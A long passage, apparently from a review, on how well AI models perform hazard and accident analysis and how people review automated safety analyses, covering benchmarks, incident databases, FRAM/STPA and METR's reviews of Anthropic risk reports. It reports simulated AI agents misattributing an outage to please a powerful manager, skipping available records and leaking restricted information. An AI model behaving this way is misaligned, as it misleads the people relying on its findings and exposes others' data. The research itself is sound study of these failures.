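Facts about organizations take longer to collect, but accident investigators do collect them. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes 103 American accident reports from the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board in its benchmark, HypoArena. GPT-5.4 first turned each report into a factual record, keeping details such as instrument readings, maintenance history, operating procedures and earlier near misses, and removing the official cause, the recommendations and phrases such as "contributed to". The models under test read this record and proposed several explanations, each with supporting facts. Their instructions were to look for organizational as well as technical weaknesses.

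For comparison, GPT-5.4 also wrote about four "reference" explanations per accident after reading the whole report, including the investigators' analysis. It had instructions to identify the official cause and then approach the accident from another angle or at another level of detail, so the reference explanations are not the official findings.

An accident can have several reasonable explanations, so the benchmark has no answer key. Instead, a language model called Seed 2.0 Pro acted as judge. It read the record and two anonymous sets of explanations, and decided which set was better and by how much. It then repeated the comparison with the sets in the opposite order, in case it favoured whichever came first. A statistical model converted all the verdicts into ratings centred on 1500, much as chess federations rate players from the results of their games. Zhong and colleagues also repeated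 the contest with a second judge, MiMo V2 Pro, and had the first judge score each set on its own from 1 to 5. The leading results for the safety cases were:

| Source of the explanations | Rating, first judge | Rating, second judge | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1721.6 | 1609.9 | 4.62 |
| Reference | 1674.3 | 1567.2 | 4.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1668.4 | 1574.3 | 4.57 |
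| Kimi K2.6 | 1633.5 | 1569.3 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1630.7 | 1542.1 | 4.66 |

With the first judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to beat the reference. If the ratings work like chess ratings, its 47-point lead means it would win about 57 of every 100 comparisons. With the second judge, three models beat the reference. But when the first judge scored each set separately, the reference scored higher than every model. The two judges also disagreed on about a third of comparisons in the safety cases. Human experts checked the first judge's verdicts in finance, social science and biomedicine, but not in safety.

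The result is therefore closer to a draw than to a win for the model. Even a draw is impressive, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only the facts, while GPT-5.4 wrote the reference using both the facts and the investigators' analysis. This is the best evidence so far that these tools are not limited by their ability to draw conclusions. Stronger models have since come out and would probably do better.

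But investigators had already collected the facts by interviewing staff, reading recorders and searching maintenance files, and they knew that there had been an accident and roughly where to look. A record that mentions a missed inspection directs attention to inspections, while someone analysing a deployment beforehand has to decide which of many ordinary details to ask about. The judge is also told to treat anything absent from the record as speculation, so a model that correctly guessed at an unrecorded staffing problem would probably lose points.

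Zhong and colleagues tested whether a better method would help models working from the same facts. They offered the models techniques from intelligence analysis, such as the "premortem", in which the analyst assumes that the leading explanation is wrong and works out why. Averaged across the benchmark's six subject areas, the techniques raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 88 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by nearly 60. In several of the runs that the researchers inspected, a model's reasoning covered a range of plausible explanations, but its final answer left some of them out. If this happened in a hazard analysis, the reader would not know that the model had identified the missing hazard.

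### Past incidents

An analyst who cannot visit a workplace can still find out what has gone wrong at others. The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly news stories, that members of the public submit and editors review. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) analysed all 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025. GPT-5 classified 286 of them as having happened at work, and matched 214 of those to tasks on a list, such as gathering legal research.

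The researchers had asked 202 workers what an AI system should be like when it does these tasks, using twelve pairs of opposite traits such as "imaginative" and "practical". GPT-5 then processed the news stories and answered two questions about each task in each incident, such as whether the AI was too imaginative and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had been practical. If the first answer was yes, the second was no, and workers preferred a practical system for that task, the researchers counted the mismatch as a cause. They found at least one such mismatch in 179 of the 214 incidents, their headline figure of 83%.

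The figure is less informative than it sounds, because almost any error by an AI system can count as a mismatch with what workers want. In the most common mismatch, the AI was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". A lawyer who files citations that an AI invented can fairly be said to have wanted a less imaginative system, but the incident also might not have happened if a colleague had looked up the citations or the lawyer had had another day. GPT-5 answered only questions about the AI's traits, so it could not name a deadline or a missing check as the cause. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not rule out causes outside the twelve pairs.

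Two researchers reviewed GPT-5's answers on 100 incidents and almost always agreed with them, which suggests that GPT-5 read the stories sensibly. But the researchers relied on the same stories, so their agreement can't show that the stories contain the real causes. The study also attributes about three-quarters of the mismatches to developers' design choices, but it infers those choices from a survey of 197 developers, who had presumably not built the systems in question.

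News stories rarely describe how an organization works, because a reporter needs a willing insider to find out. The reporter may have a court filing, an angry customer and a statement from the company, but usually has no right to see rotas or training records. Coverage of Amazon's system for dismissing delivery drivers was one exception. It reported that human feedback was rare and quoted an engineer on how the company saw the programme.

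Events also enter the database only if they become news. The batch-signing ward could send wrong lists home for years without any press coverage. If one patient died and the family went to a newspaper, it would probably report that an AI system had left out a blood thinner. Errors that staff catch would almost never appear, so the database would contain almost nothing about safeguards such as the nurses' bedside check. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues note that their data mostly cover newsworthy events in the United States and may miss workers' everyday experience.

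The database also doesn't record how many organizations used similar systems without trouble, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from it. It is still useful as a list of things that have happened. Incidents in which AI made things up rose after 2022, probably because generative AI spread. That rise is a good reason for a law firm to worry about invented citations, but it doesn't show whether anyone at the firm checks them.

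Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff send voluntary, confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, some of which describe distraction, confusion and breakdowns in communication. These reports are a better source than news stories because they come from people who do the work, so they are closer to work-as-done, but they contain only what the writer chooses to disclose.

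In *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems*, Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2026) had three small language models generate hazards in the style of these reports. Given an outcome, such as a declared emergency, a model had to choose contributing factors from fixed lists and write a narrative combining them. Some prompts also included three past reports with the same outcome. The researchers then scored how much each set of factors differed from the most similar of 1,993 real reports they had set aside, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

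With the three examples, the average distance fell from 0.80 to 0.54 for Llama 3.1, from 0.75 to 0.61 for Phi-3.5, and from 0.81 to 0.75 for Ministral. The share of unusable output, such as a scenario with the wrong outcome, fell from 47% to 23% for Ministral but rose from 4% to 13% for Llama. Training the models on 1,000 past reports mostly made the results worse. Without examples in the prompt, the trained models produced unusable output at least 86% of the time. Much larger models would probably manage the format easily.

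Older search algorithms that use no language model chose factors about as well as the best version of the tool. The past reports therefore seem to have contributed more than any special ability of the language models did.

Mascia and colleagues judged whether scenarios were realistic by how closely they resembled something already reported, and did not ask pilots or safety analysts. By a "novel" scenario they mean a new combination of known factors. They note that the measure is conservative, because a scenario could be realistic without resembling any report in the set. This is a serious limitation for an analyst looking for local hazards, because a danger peculiar to one airline's roster would score poorly. The tool's separate plausibility score has a related limitation, since it depends on whether factors have occurred together with that outcome at least once, and not on how often. Like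 the sentence about pharmacists who approve drafts unread, the scenarios describe what could happen somewhere.

### When the cause is only implied

Even a report from inside an organization can leave readers to infer the organizational cause. In *G-SHARE*, Xiao, Du and colleagues (2026) studied 266 reports of human error at Chinese nuclear plants, each about 30 to 120 Chinese characters long, or a few sentences at most. Their system guided a language model through the nine questions in an industry guideline, such as whether a procedure existed and whether it was correct. The answers determined which of seven categories the report was assigned to, including "violation" and "management deficiency".

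An expert with more than 15 years' experience classified 30 of the reports, and the best version of the system agreed with the expert on 25 (83%). Because 23 of the 30 were violations, a program that always answered "violation" would have scored 77%. The system identified none of the three management deficiencies. In two of them it missed the faulty procedure and classified the event as a violation, and it attributed the third to insufficient knowledge. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model tends to attribute events to the operator when a report only implies that the procedure was defective.

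Better instructions made the system more accurate overall but did not help with this problem. With the first version of the instructions, the system agreed with the expert on half of the 30 cases and classified three of the 266 reports as management deficiencies. With the improved version, it classified 262 of the reports as violations and none as management deficiencies. Three known cases are too few to measure the error rate, but a manager who received those results would probably retrain the operators and leave the procedures unchanged.

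The model's failure may be partly due to missing information. The expert had so little text that they may have relied on experience of similar plants to recognize a faulty procedure. Giving the model the procedure itself would show how much the missing information mattered, but Xiao and colleagues did not try this.

### When a colleague has already named the cause

Extra documents also do not help an analyst who does not open them. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) built small simulated companies in which AI agents do office work and all the relevant documents exist. In one, an agent reviews an outage that a colleague has blamed on a supplier, although the company's records show that the cause was internal.

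The researchers ran this simulation 480 times across ten models and varied who made the false claim. The agents wrongly blamed the supplier in 1.7% of runs when an intern made the claim and in 20.0% when a vice president with power over the reviewer made it. In the vice president runs, the agents named some wrong cause 37.5% of the time and opened fewer of the records. Four models never blamed the supplier in those runs, while Grok 4.20 did so in 8 of 12.

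A follow-up of 48 runs tested the effects of title and power separately. Power over the reviewer raised the share of wrong conclusions by 25 percentage points, while the title alone did not raise it. With so few runs, the effect of power could still be due to chance. But the main result is a warning for any company that wants an AI agent to investigate its own practices, because managers may have given their explanation before the agent begins. Boeing's approving engineers also faced pressure, and software may not be immune to it.

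Ma and colleagues added an independent check of the evidence before the review entered the official record, and the agents then blamed the supplier in none of 20 runs. The researchers tested this check with only one model configuration.

In another simulation, an agent could ask what information a requester had permission to see. It never asked in 90 runs, and restricted information reached an unauthorized person in 70 of them. An agent may therefore fail to look up a crucial fact that is available to it.

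An agent assigned to look for failures does much better. Ma and colleagues gave an "auditor" agent the messages, actions and rules from 100 runs, along with documents that the working agents had never opened. The researchers knew that 44 of the runs contained a particular failure, so they could measure recall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro found all 44, Kimi K2.6 found 41, and Grok 4.20 found only 18. All four had the same records, so the choice of model still matters even when the auditor has all the facts.

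Precision is less clear. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs that did not contain the known failure. If all of those reports were false alarms, its precision would be 57% (44 of the 77 runs it flagged). But many of these runs probably contained real problems of other kinds. In a later batch, Ma and colleagues examined 30 such additional findings and classified 28 as related risks or operational failures.

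This test comes closest to a proper recall test for organizational failures, and the best models did very well. But the researchers had built the organizations, so everything that mattered happened in a message, a document or a database. In a real company, some of it also happens in unrecorded conversations, such as when someone tells a colleague to sign a document and promises to explain later.

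### How far the extra facts helped

| Facts supplied | What improved | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| A user's circumstances | The judge could tell safe advice from unsafe advice for that person | Facts that users do not mention, and anything about an organization |
| Investigators' evidence | The best model's explanations rivalled those of a model that had read the investigators' analysis | A way to know before an accident which facts to collect |
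| News reports of AI incidents | Analysts could see which failures recur | Staffing, deadlines, working safeguards and the number of uses without trouble |
| Confidential aviation reports | Scenarios came closer to real events | How common each hazard is, and hazards that nobody has reported |
| Very short reports of human error | The system could recognize most violations | Enough detail to notice a faulty procedure |
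| Complete records of a simulated company | The best auditors found every known failure | Whatever people do without leaving a record |

Evidence from the organization being analyzed helped the tool most, especially when someone had selected the relevant facts or told it to search all the evidence. Reports from other organizations mainly improved the list of possible hazards.

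## What happens when people review an automated analysis

Organizations usually guard against a poor automated analysis by having a person review it. A clinical safety officer or ward pharmacist might know facts that the written description left out, and could add the hazards that follow from them. Whether reviewers do this depends on how the generated list affects their own search for hazards and on what the organization wants from the review.

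### The competence shadow

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique argues that reading a generated analysis makes people worse at finding what it lacks. The paper defines quality, *Q*, as the share of a system's safety-critical issues that somebody identifies, which is the same as recall. Four mechanisms reduce what a reviewer adds, and each has a number for how much of the reviewer's ability remains:

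| Mechanism | What happens to the reviewer | Ability that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The list suggests what counts as a hazard, so the reviewer thinks of more hazards of the same kind | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the listed items takes up most of the effort, because it has a clear end and shows progress | 0.3 |
| Doubt | The reviewer drops some of their own findings because the AI did not mention them | 0.7 |
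| Time | Managers see the AI finish a draft in minutes and cut the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 |

The four numbers multiply to 0.1008, so the reviewer keeps about a tenth of their ability to find hazards the AI missed.

Siddique chose these numbers as plausible values rather than measuring them, and says so. The claim that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking is also the author's estimate.

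The effect depends on how people and the AI divide the work. In Siddique's examples, which also use illustrative figures, an analyst working alone finds 85% of the hazards (*H* = 0.85) and the AI finds 65% (*A* = 0.65).

Most often, the AI drafts the analysis and *k* people review it. With *m* for the product of the four mechanisms, the expected quality is:

*Q* = *A* + (1 − *A*) × [1 − (1 − *m* × *H*)ᵏ]

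With one reviewer, the share of hazards found is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.1008 × 0.85 = 0.68. Out of 100 hazards, the AI finds 65 and the reviewer adds 3, while the same person working alone would have found 85.

The analysts and the AI can also work separately and combine their lists at the end. Nobody sees the AI's list while searching, so it can't narrow anyone's thinking. Siddique assumes that they still share some blind spots, which depend on a correlation *r* of 0.3 and a probability *s* of 0.4:

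*Q* = 1 − *r* × *s* − (1 − *r*) × (1 − *H*)ᵏ × (1 − *A*)

With three analysts, this is 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88.

Another option is to let the AI do only the formatting and cross-referencing. Sometimes a real safety judgment slips into the paperwork. If this happens with probability *e* = 0.03 and affects a share *d* = 0.5 of the hazards, then:

*Q* = *H* × (1 − *e* × *d*) = 0.85 × 0.985 = 0.84

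Finally, the analyst can finish a list first and then ask the AI what is missing. Here *p* = 0.7 is the chance that the analyst accepts a correct suggestion, and *v* = 0.3 is how far the analyst's list narrows the AI's search:

*Q* = *H* + (1 − *H*) × *p* × (1 − *v*) × *A* = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90

This ranking is less certain than it looks, partly because the example of separate work has three analysts and the example of reviewing has one. Using three reviewers instead of one would raise the quality of a reviewed draft from 68% to 73%. One analyst working separately from the AI would score 84%, slightly below the 85% for the same analyst with no AI. That can't be right, since adding a second list doesn't remove anything from the first. The error arises because the formula deducts shared blind spots from the combined list but not from the lone analyst's score.

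The top score also depends on the analyst having enough time. Siddique writes that managers could shorten the analyst's first search as well, but the formula leaves this out. The same 40% cut would lower the quality of the analyst-first arrangement from 90% to 67%, about the same as a reviewed draft. An organization that adopted this arrangement to save time could therefore lose most of its benefit.

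The warning about reviewed drafts does not depend on the exact numbers. If the AI finds 65% of the hazards, a reviewer has to keep about two-thirds of their ability for the reviewed draft to match what they would find alone, so the four mechanisms could be much weaker than Siddique assumes and still do harm. A better AI could also offset the harm. Siddique says it would need to find 74% of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives about 84%. Newer models might well reach that on hazards that follow from a description.

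A tool that has only the description, however, finds almost none of the hazards that depend on local facts. Suppose a ward has eight such hazards and its pharmacist, working alone, would identify 85% of them, or about seven. On Siddique's numbers, the same pharmacist reviewing a generated list would add fewer than one. The loss could be smaller in practice, since people often notice the most obvious hazards early, so 30% of the effort may produce more than 30% of the findings.

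### What experiments have measured

People often rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which psychologists call *automation bias*. It can lead them to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss a problem that the software did not flag (an error of omission). A 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors when it compared people monitoring a simulated flight with and without a computer aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. People who had it missed events it did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

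The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, so no single percentage applies to every reviewer.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how AI advice affected medical experts who judged whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells. The experts gave an estimate, received the AI's advice, and could then revise their estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. Under time pressure, they abandoned correct judgments about as often, but their estimates were less accurate.

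Wrong advice was more persuasive than the 7% rate suggests, because that rate is a share of all 560 assessments. An expert could make this error only when their own judgment was right and the AI's was wrong, and many of the assessments were not such cases. The experts had also committed to an estimate before they saw the advice. This is one way to reduce over-reliance, and it resembles Siddique's arrangement in which the analyst goes first, but it did not prevent the errors here.

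This experiment is still a poor guide to hazard reviews, because the experts had to judge one number, which the AI always supplied, while a hazard reviewer has to notice what is missing. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) suggests why this is harder. Explanations can increase people's over-reliance on an AI system, but they reduce it when checking the output is much easier than doing the task alone. A pharmacist can quickly check whether a listed hazard is plausible, but has to redo most of the analysis to check whether the list is complete.

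Siddique also cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants. On a task beyond the AI's abilities at the time, the consultants who used it performed 19 percentage points worse. Models can now do much more, but they still can't account for facts missing from their input, so the result remains relevant. However, the consultants were solving a business problem, and nobody asked them to look for missing hazards.

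A second language model could replace the human reviewer, but it may also rely too much on the automated analysis. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that look for security flaws in code rely too much on a conventional scanning program's reports that the code is safe. It also tests remedies that researchers have tried with people, such as making the model commit to an answer before it sees the scanner's results.

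Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on people who review generated hazard analyses, although Siddique calls for one. It would not be hard for researchers to take a ward whose hazards they know, remove several from a generated list, and have half of a group of safety officers search with the list and half without it. If the officers with the list found fewer than two-thirds as many of the removed hazards as the others did, a tool as good as the one in Siddique's example would make the analysis worse.

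### Why organizations accept uninformative analyses

A reviewer who finds a missing hazard has to persuade someone to act on it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, examine safety activities that gave people far more confidence than knowledge. They call this *probative blindness*. The term describes a particular activity, so the same method can be informative on one occasion and probatively blind on another. An analysis that overlooks local facts becomes probatively blind when managers take it as evidence that their ward is safe.

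In January 2013, batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, causing a fire on one parked aircraft and an emergency landing by another. The battery maker, GS Yuasa, had driven a nail through one cell in a 2006 test and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the battery system, relied on this conclusion in its risk analysis. Boeing reviewed the work of both companies, and the FAA reviewed Boeing's, but none of them found the mistake.

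The safety assessment estimated that a battery cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. Both failures happened in the first 52,000 flight hours. That is one per 26,000 hours, nearly 400,000 times the estimated maximum rate. Each reviewer knew that others had already judged the battery safe, which made it easier to approve.

Another case shows how an analysis can drop risks that an organization already knows about. In February 2009, the Australian government announced a programme to subsidize home insulation. At a meeting that month, industry representatives warned officials about the risk of electrocution from foil insulation and described deaths in New Zealand. The officials then held risk workshops with outside consultants, but the risk register they finished in April no longer covered training, competence or workplace safety. Four installers died between October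 2009 and February 2010, two of them by electrocution through foil they had fastened with metal staples.

Rae and Alexander suggest several circumstances that make such failures more likely. People may already believe that the system is safe, may mainly want to comply with a standard, or may have no time left to fix anything they find. All of these could easily apply to a hospital that has bought an AI system and needs a safety case before the launch date. People also examine unwelcome results more critically than welcome ones. Before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the crew blamed unfavourable pressure readings on the test and repeated it under different conditions. A manager can easily rerun a language model until it gives an acceptable rating, or dismiss an inconvenient hazard as something the model made up.

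Rae and Alexander chose four prominent failures, so their work can't show how common probative blindness is, and they call their explanations of its causes cautious hypotheses. None of the cases involved AI. But other researchers have reached similar conclusions from different material.

The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), used the term *fantasy documents* for plans that promise control over events nobody knows how to control, such as a huge oil spill. Clarke argued that these plans serve mainly to persuade the public, and sometimes the organizations themselves, that experts have the danger under control. Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish *safety work*, what an organization does in the name of safety, from the *safety of work*, whether people are protected while they do their jobs. A hospital could greatly increase its safety work by completing a hazard log for every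 product while the pharmacist still signed lists in batches.

Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae asked in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks* (2022) how written safety documents can make an organization less safe. Hutchinson has also studied health and safety audits. According to Bateman, on the forum of the New Zealand magazine Safeguard, that research found audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that precede disasters and served more as a source of comfort. NHS Providers, which represents English hospital trusts, warns that it is tempting to take comfort in the many things that go right and pay too little attention to the minority that go wrong.

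Siddique points out that two FMEA worksheets can look identical even though one reflects careful human reasoning and the other contains generated entries that somebody merely accepted. An outside assessor may therefore be unable to tell which kind they have received. This is the same difficulty as with the two wards, except that here the hidden difference is in how people produced the analysis.

### A risk report from an AI company

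In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models could cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions, and judged the risk low. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the internal version, which contained examples left out of the public version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but those examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

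This case shows that a careful reader of a public safety document can form too favourable a view because of what the document omits. People wrote and reviewed this report, so the case is not evidence about automated tools. Even METR's reviewers relied on the company's account, since they worked only from the internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight.

A later METR team had much more non-public data when it wrote *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI could speed up research. It also agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access mattered.

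### What written analyses are good for

Organizations still have reason to write risk analyses. Filling in a worksheet makes people answer questions they might not have thought to ask. Rae and Alexander themselves note that trying to prove a design safe can expose bugs or ambiguous requirements. The employees who wrote the Australian risk register discussed the right hazard, and keeping it in the register might have saved lives.

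Documents can also establish who has to do what. According to HSSIB, aviation, nuclear power and rail greatly reduced harm after they built safety management into their formal structures, with named people accountable at the most senior level. The Australian programme left it unclear who was responsible for identifying risks. The consultants later said they had only run the process while officials identified the risks, and the officials said they had hired the consultants for their expertise.

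Outsiders can challenge a written argument more easily than an unwritten belief. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that an earlier report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Similarly, because Boeing had used a specific number, investigators could criticize its assumption that 737 MAX pilots would respond within four seconds.

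A vague document is harder to criticize. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. A generated safety case can have the same fault. On the batch-signing ward, an inspector would find it hard to disprove "A pharmacist reviews each draft", because the pharmacist does approve every draft. The inspector could test "The pharmacist opens each draft and compares it with the current orders", for example against the approval log.

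## Ways of bringing working practice into the analysis

An inspector can check a precise claim about the ward against the approval log, but someone has to know the ward well enough to write it. Researchers and safety engineers have proposed several ways to bring this knowledge into an analysis. An analyst can use a model that can represent the organization, observe the work, or have software read the traces the work leaves. Few of these methods come with evidence that they find more hazards, so much of the case for each depends on which missing facts it could supply.

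### Putting the organization into the model

An STPA control structure can include anyone who directs anyone else, so an analyst can extend it from the ward up to the hospital's board, the software supplier and the regulator. HSSIB did this for English prescribing software. On the invented ward, the chief pharmacist's rota becomes a control action, which is unsafe if it gives one pharmacist two wards on a busy afternoon. The analyst would also notice that the chief pharmacist's only feedback is a monthly count of approved lists, which is the same whether or not anyone reads the drafts. The diagram shows this gap, but the analyst would have to visit the ward to find out whether the ward pharmacist has stopped reading them.

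Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE. They developed it on three systems: a Dutch algorithm that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian one that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each system, covering both its development and its use.

In PHASE, an AI system's place in the diagram depends on how the organization uses it. The sepsis algorithm is meant to advise doctors, who make the final decision. If a hospital makes its use mandatory, the algorithm constrains those decisions and in effect becomes a controller. The supplier's description would be the same in either case, so PHASE gives the analyst a reason to ask how this hospital uses the algorithm. Rismani and colleagues also found organizational hazards in development, such as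 model developers who get no feedback from the people who collected their data, and safety requirements that arrive too late to meet before a deadline. They added a class of scenarios in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the safeguards.

The analyses drew on very different amounts of information. For the sepsis algorithm, the lead author had one preliminary meeting with the developers and relied mainly on a published paper. The insulin system analysis drew on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the image generator analysis on eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. Both medical systems were still in development, so nobody could observe wards or patients using them. The analysts checked the hazards they found against the literature and with experts, but no second team analyzed the same systems by another method. The case studies therefore show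 that analysts can find organizational hazards with PHASE, but not that they find more than they would with other methods.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends STPA to companies that develop the most capable AI models. Their published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. In one of Mylius's scenarios, a team delays shutting down a compromised system because the company wants to finish an important research project and the security staff lack the authority to insist. Mylius based the analysis on a published scenario instead of a real company, so it doesn't show that this hazard is present anywhere, only that it is possible. Mylius also acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same factors.

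The most concrete figures on the effort and benefit of STPA come from a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites from a 2021 account by Falzone and Thomas. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done it at the outset. This judgement was made in hindsight and concerns reliability, not injuries, and Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook. Even so, preventing four major incidents would justify that much work.

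The pilot took about 90 working days, assuming each engineer gave half their time. The average English hospital trust has less than three days of a safety officer's time for each deployment. In response to worries about cost, Mylius says a team can restrict the analysis to the most serious losses and reuse much of it for other products. But reuse saves time mainly on the parts that describe the product, and the team would still have to redo the parts that differ between wards for every ward.

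### Functional resonance on the ward

Hollnagel's *functional resonance analysis method* (FRAM) starts from what people do, not from who controls whom. The analyst lists the activities, which Hollnagel calls functions, and describes each by six aspects. The output of one function can be the input, resource, precondition, control or time limit of another. After talking to staff on the invented ward, an analyst might describe two of its functions like this:

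| Aspect | Pharmacist checks the draft | Nurse reads the list aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The software's draft | The approved list |
| Output | An approved list | Agreement with the tablets, or a call to the pharmacist |
| Precondition | The doctors have entered their last change | The nurse knows about the habit |
| Resource | Two hours for 40 drafts | The tablets the patient brought in |
| Control | The written procedure and the "uncertain" marks | None |
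| Time | Before the patient's transport arrives | Just before the patient leaves |

The analyst then asks how each output varies on ordinary days, such as by being late or less thorough than usual, and traces how that variation affects the functions that depend on that output. When the supplier's update marks fewer drafts as uncertain, the pharmacist's check becomes less thorough, and the bedside reading has to catch more errors. That works until a temporary nurse is on duty or a patient arrives without any tablets. Each variation is harmless alone, but together they send someone home without a blood thinner. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance.

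FRAM works well for unwritten safeguards because it includes an activity whether or not anyone ordered it. An STPA analyst starting from the official lines of authority could easily leave out the bedside reading. But the analyst learns about the reading from the nurses. A language model filling in the same table from the managers' three sentences would have no reason to include the right-hand column.

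Published uses of FRAM are mostly case studies, which are weak evidence that it finds more hazards than another method would in the same time. FRAM has no fixed rule for when to stop adding functions, so two analysts can produce quite different models of the same ward. A realistic model can have dozens of functions, and the connections between them become hard to follow.

### Whether a number can carry this information

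A separate diagram for each product is not much help to a manager who needs to compare a hundred of them. Flehmig and colleagues propose a multiplier called *socio-technical alignment*, which can take any value above 0 and up to 2. Values below 1 reduce the calculated risk because staff, technology and organization fit together well, and values above 1 increase it because they fit badly. The analyst estimates the multiplier from three components: how clearly the system's task and limits are explained, how competent the operators are and how much they trust the system, and how strong the safety culture and training are. Flehmig and colleagues don't specify how to weight these components or where the data would come from.

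If the term works as an ordinary multiplier, its upper limit is too low. The scale can reduce a risk by any factor but can at most double it, and departures from procedure can increase a risk far more than that. An analyst who assumes that pharmacists follow the procedure would calculate 0.2 wrong lists a day. The highest possible multiplier raises this to 0.4, but the batch-signing ward sends home 2.8.

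Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, start from the tendency of organizations to underestimate risks when they are optimistic or in a hurry. Instead of asking an assessor how likely a failure is, they list 64 factors that someone can document, such as the sensitivity of the data or the frequency of security incidents. As a rule of thumb, the ratings for likelihood and impact start at 1 and rise by one for each factor that applies, up to 5. A system that exposes valuable, very sensitive data about many users would score at least 4 for impact. The score is then:

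risk score = likelihood × impact × (1 − control effectiveness / 5)

Suppose both wards score 3 for likelihood and 4 for impact. A manager who believes in the pharmacist's check might rate its effectiveness at 4, which gives 12 × 0.2 = 2.4. Someone who knew about the batches might rate it at 1, which gives 12 × 0.8 = 9.6. The difference between the wards comes entirely from that rating, which the 64 factors do not determine, because they feed into likelihood and impact. A rating of 5 would reduce the score to zero even if the remaining errors could kill someone.

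Murphy and Matthews say that their framework needs testing in real organizations. The idea behind it is sound, since asking for evidence leaves less room for wishful thinking. But some observable facts can mislead. A ward may have a low count of past incidents because it is careful or because it does not report them. For the medication lists, better indicators would be the share of drafts that pharmacists approve without opening, the number of drafts per pharmacist-hour, and the share of shifts that temporary nurses work.

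A number can record a measurement, such as a catch rate, but not the reason for a poor result. A hospital needs to know that reason before choosing between more staff, better software and a different procedure.

### Going to see the work

Observation before deployment can supply facts that people never wrote down or wrote down wrongly. An observer would want to see the invented ward on a quiet morning, a busy afternoon and a weekend, and to ask people about their actions while they still remember them. The software is not yet in use at that point, but the observer can find out how people catch errors now, including safeguards that the software might remove, like the short note that used to remind a Toronto doctor to ask more questions. In the field studies, visits mainly revealed which hazards were present and who was containing them.

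Staff can also take part in the analysis. If the pharmacist and the nurses filled in the FRAM table together, they would probably discover within minutes that each was relying on the other, which an outsider interviewing them separately might miss. But people forget to mention routines they no longer notice, and a pharmacist may not admit to signing in batches while the chief pharmacist is in the room. French-speaking ergonomists sometimes film people at work and ask them to comment on the recording, which helps them recall forgotten routines but does little for those who are afraid to admit something. All of this also takes staff away from their other work.

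A staged trial is the earliest chance to see how people use the new system. The hospital might run the software on one ward first and plant errors in some of the drafts to measure how many the pharmacists catch. With 20 planted errors, the careful pharmacist would catch about 19 and the batch-signing pharmacist about six. A second pharmacist would have to correct the rest before any patient left. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds fake weapons to X-ray images. Trials can be unrepresentative because the first ward often has volunteers and extra support, and the trial may end before habits settle.

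*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues for field testing. Benchmarks, which give a model fixed tasks, measure its immediate output but cannot measure how people interpret that output and act on it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tried field testing in a program called ARIA. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, for which five organizations submitted seven applications. Testers asked the applications for information about television series without spoilers, for meals that suited their diets, or for travel plans.

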